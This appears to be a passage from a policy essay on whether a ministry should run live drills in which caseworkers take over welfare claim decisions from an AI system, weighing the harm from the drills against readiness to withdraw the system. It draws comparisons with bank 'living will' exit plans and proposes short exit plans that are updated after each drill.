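A drill can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Suppose caseworkers decide 500 claims during a four-week drill, get 12% of them wrong when the AI would have got 10% wrong, and take a week longer than the AI on each. The drill then causes ten extra wrong decisions and 500 extra weeks of waiting in total. The PRA also warns that a test can create its own risks, such as data theft.

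Suppose the drill reveals a fault that would have stopped all decisions for the first month of a real takeover. About 12,000 people would have waited two weeks longer on average, or 24,000 weeks in total. Judged by waiting time alone, the drill is worthwhile if the chance of ever needing that takeover is above about 2%. If only one drill in five reveals such a fault, that threshold rises to about 10%. A ministry that expects never to withdraw its system could reasonably conclude that frequent live drills do more harm than good, unless it also values citizens' power to end the delegation.

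The ministry can reduce the harm by starting with a rehearsal in which caseworkers decide copies of real claims while the AI's decisions still count. This tests the staff and records without delaying anyone's money, but it can't show whether offices would stop using the system. The ministry needs some live drills to find that out, with advance payments for anyone who waits longer than usual and a second check of every refusal.

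### Plans that become paperwork

Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises America's national banks, abstained from the vote to release the 2026 feedback on living wills. He was "skeptical that there is much incremental value in this exercise", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). He argued that regulators had imposed burdensome requirements without proper consultation, and that banks should submit plans less often. Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* notes that the regulators this time left the largest banks to examine their own capabilities, instead of telling the banks how to refine them.

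Gould has a point, since a bank can satisfy a reviewer with a well-written plan that its staff could not carry out. The ECB's figures suggest that years of requiring exit strategies had not made most critical suppliers easy to leave. But without plans, supervisors would have had nothing to check, and the American reviews found specific weaknesses that banks then fixed.

For a public AI system, parliament could ask for a shorter exit plan and more practice. It could limit the plan to ten pages, have the ministry update it after each drill, and allow only a short renewal if the ministry has not run a live drill during the term. In a drill, the fallback office will find out on the first morning if the plan still names a caseworker who retired last year.
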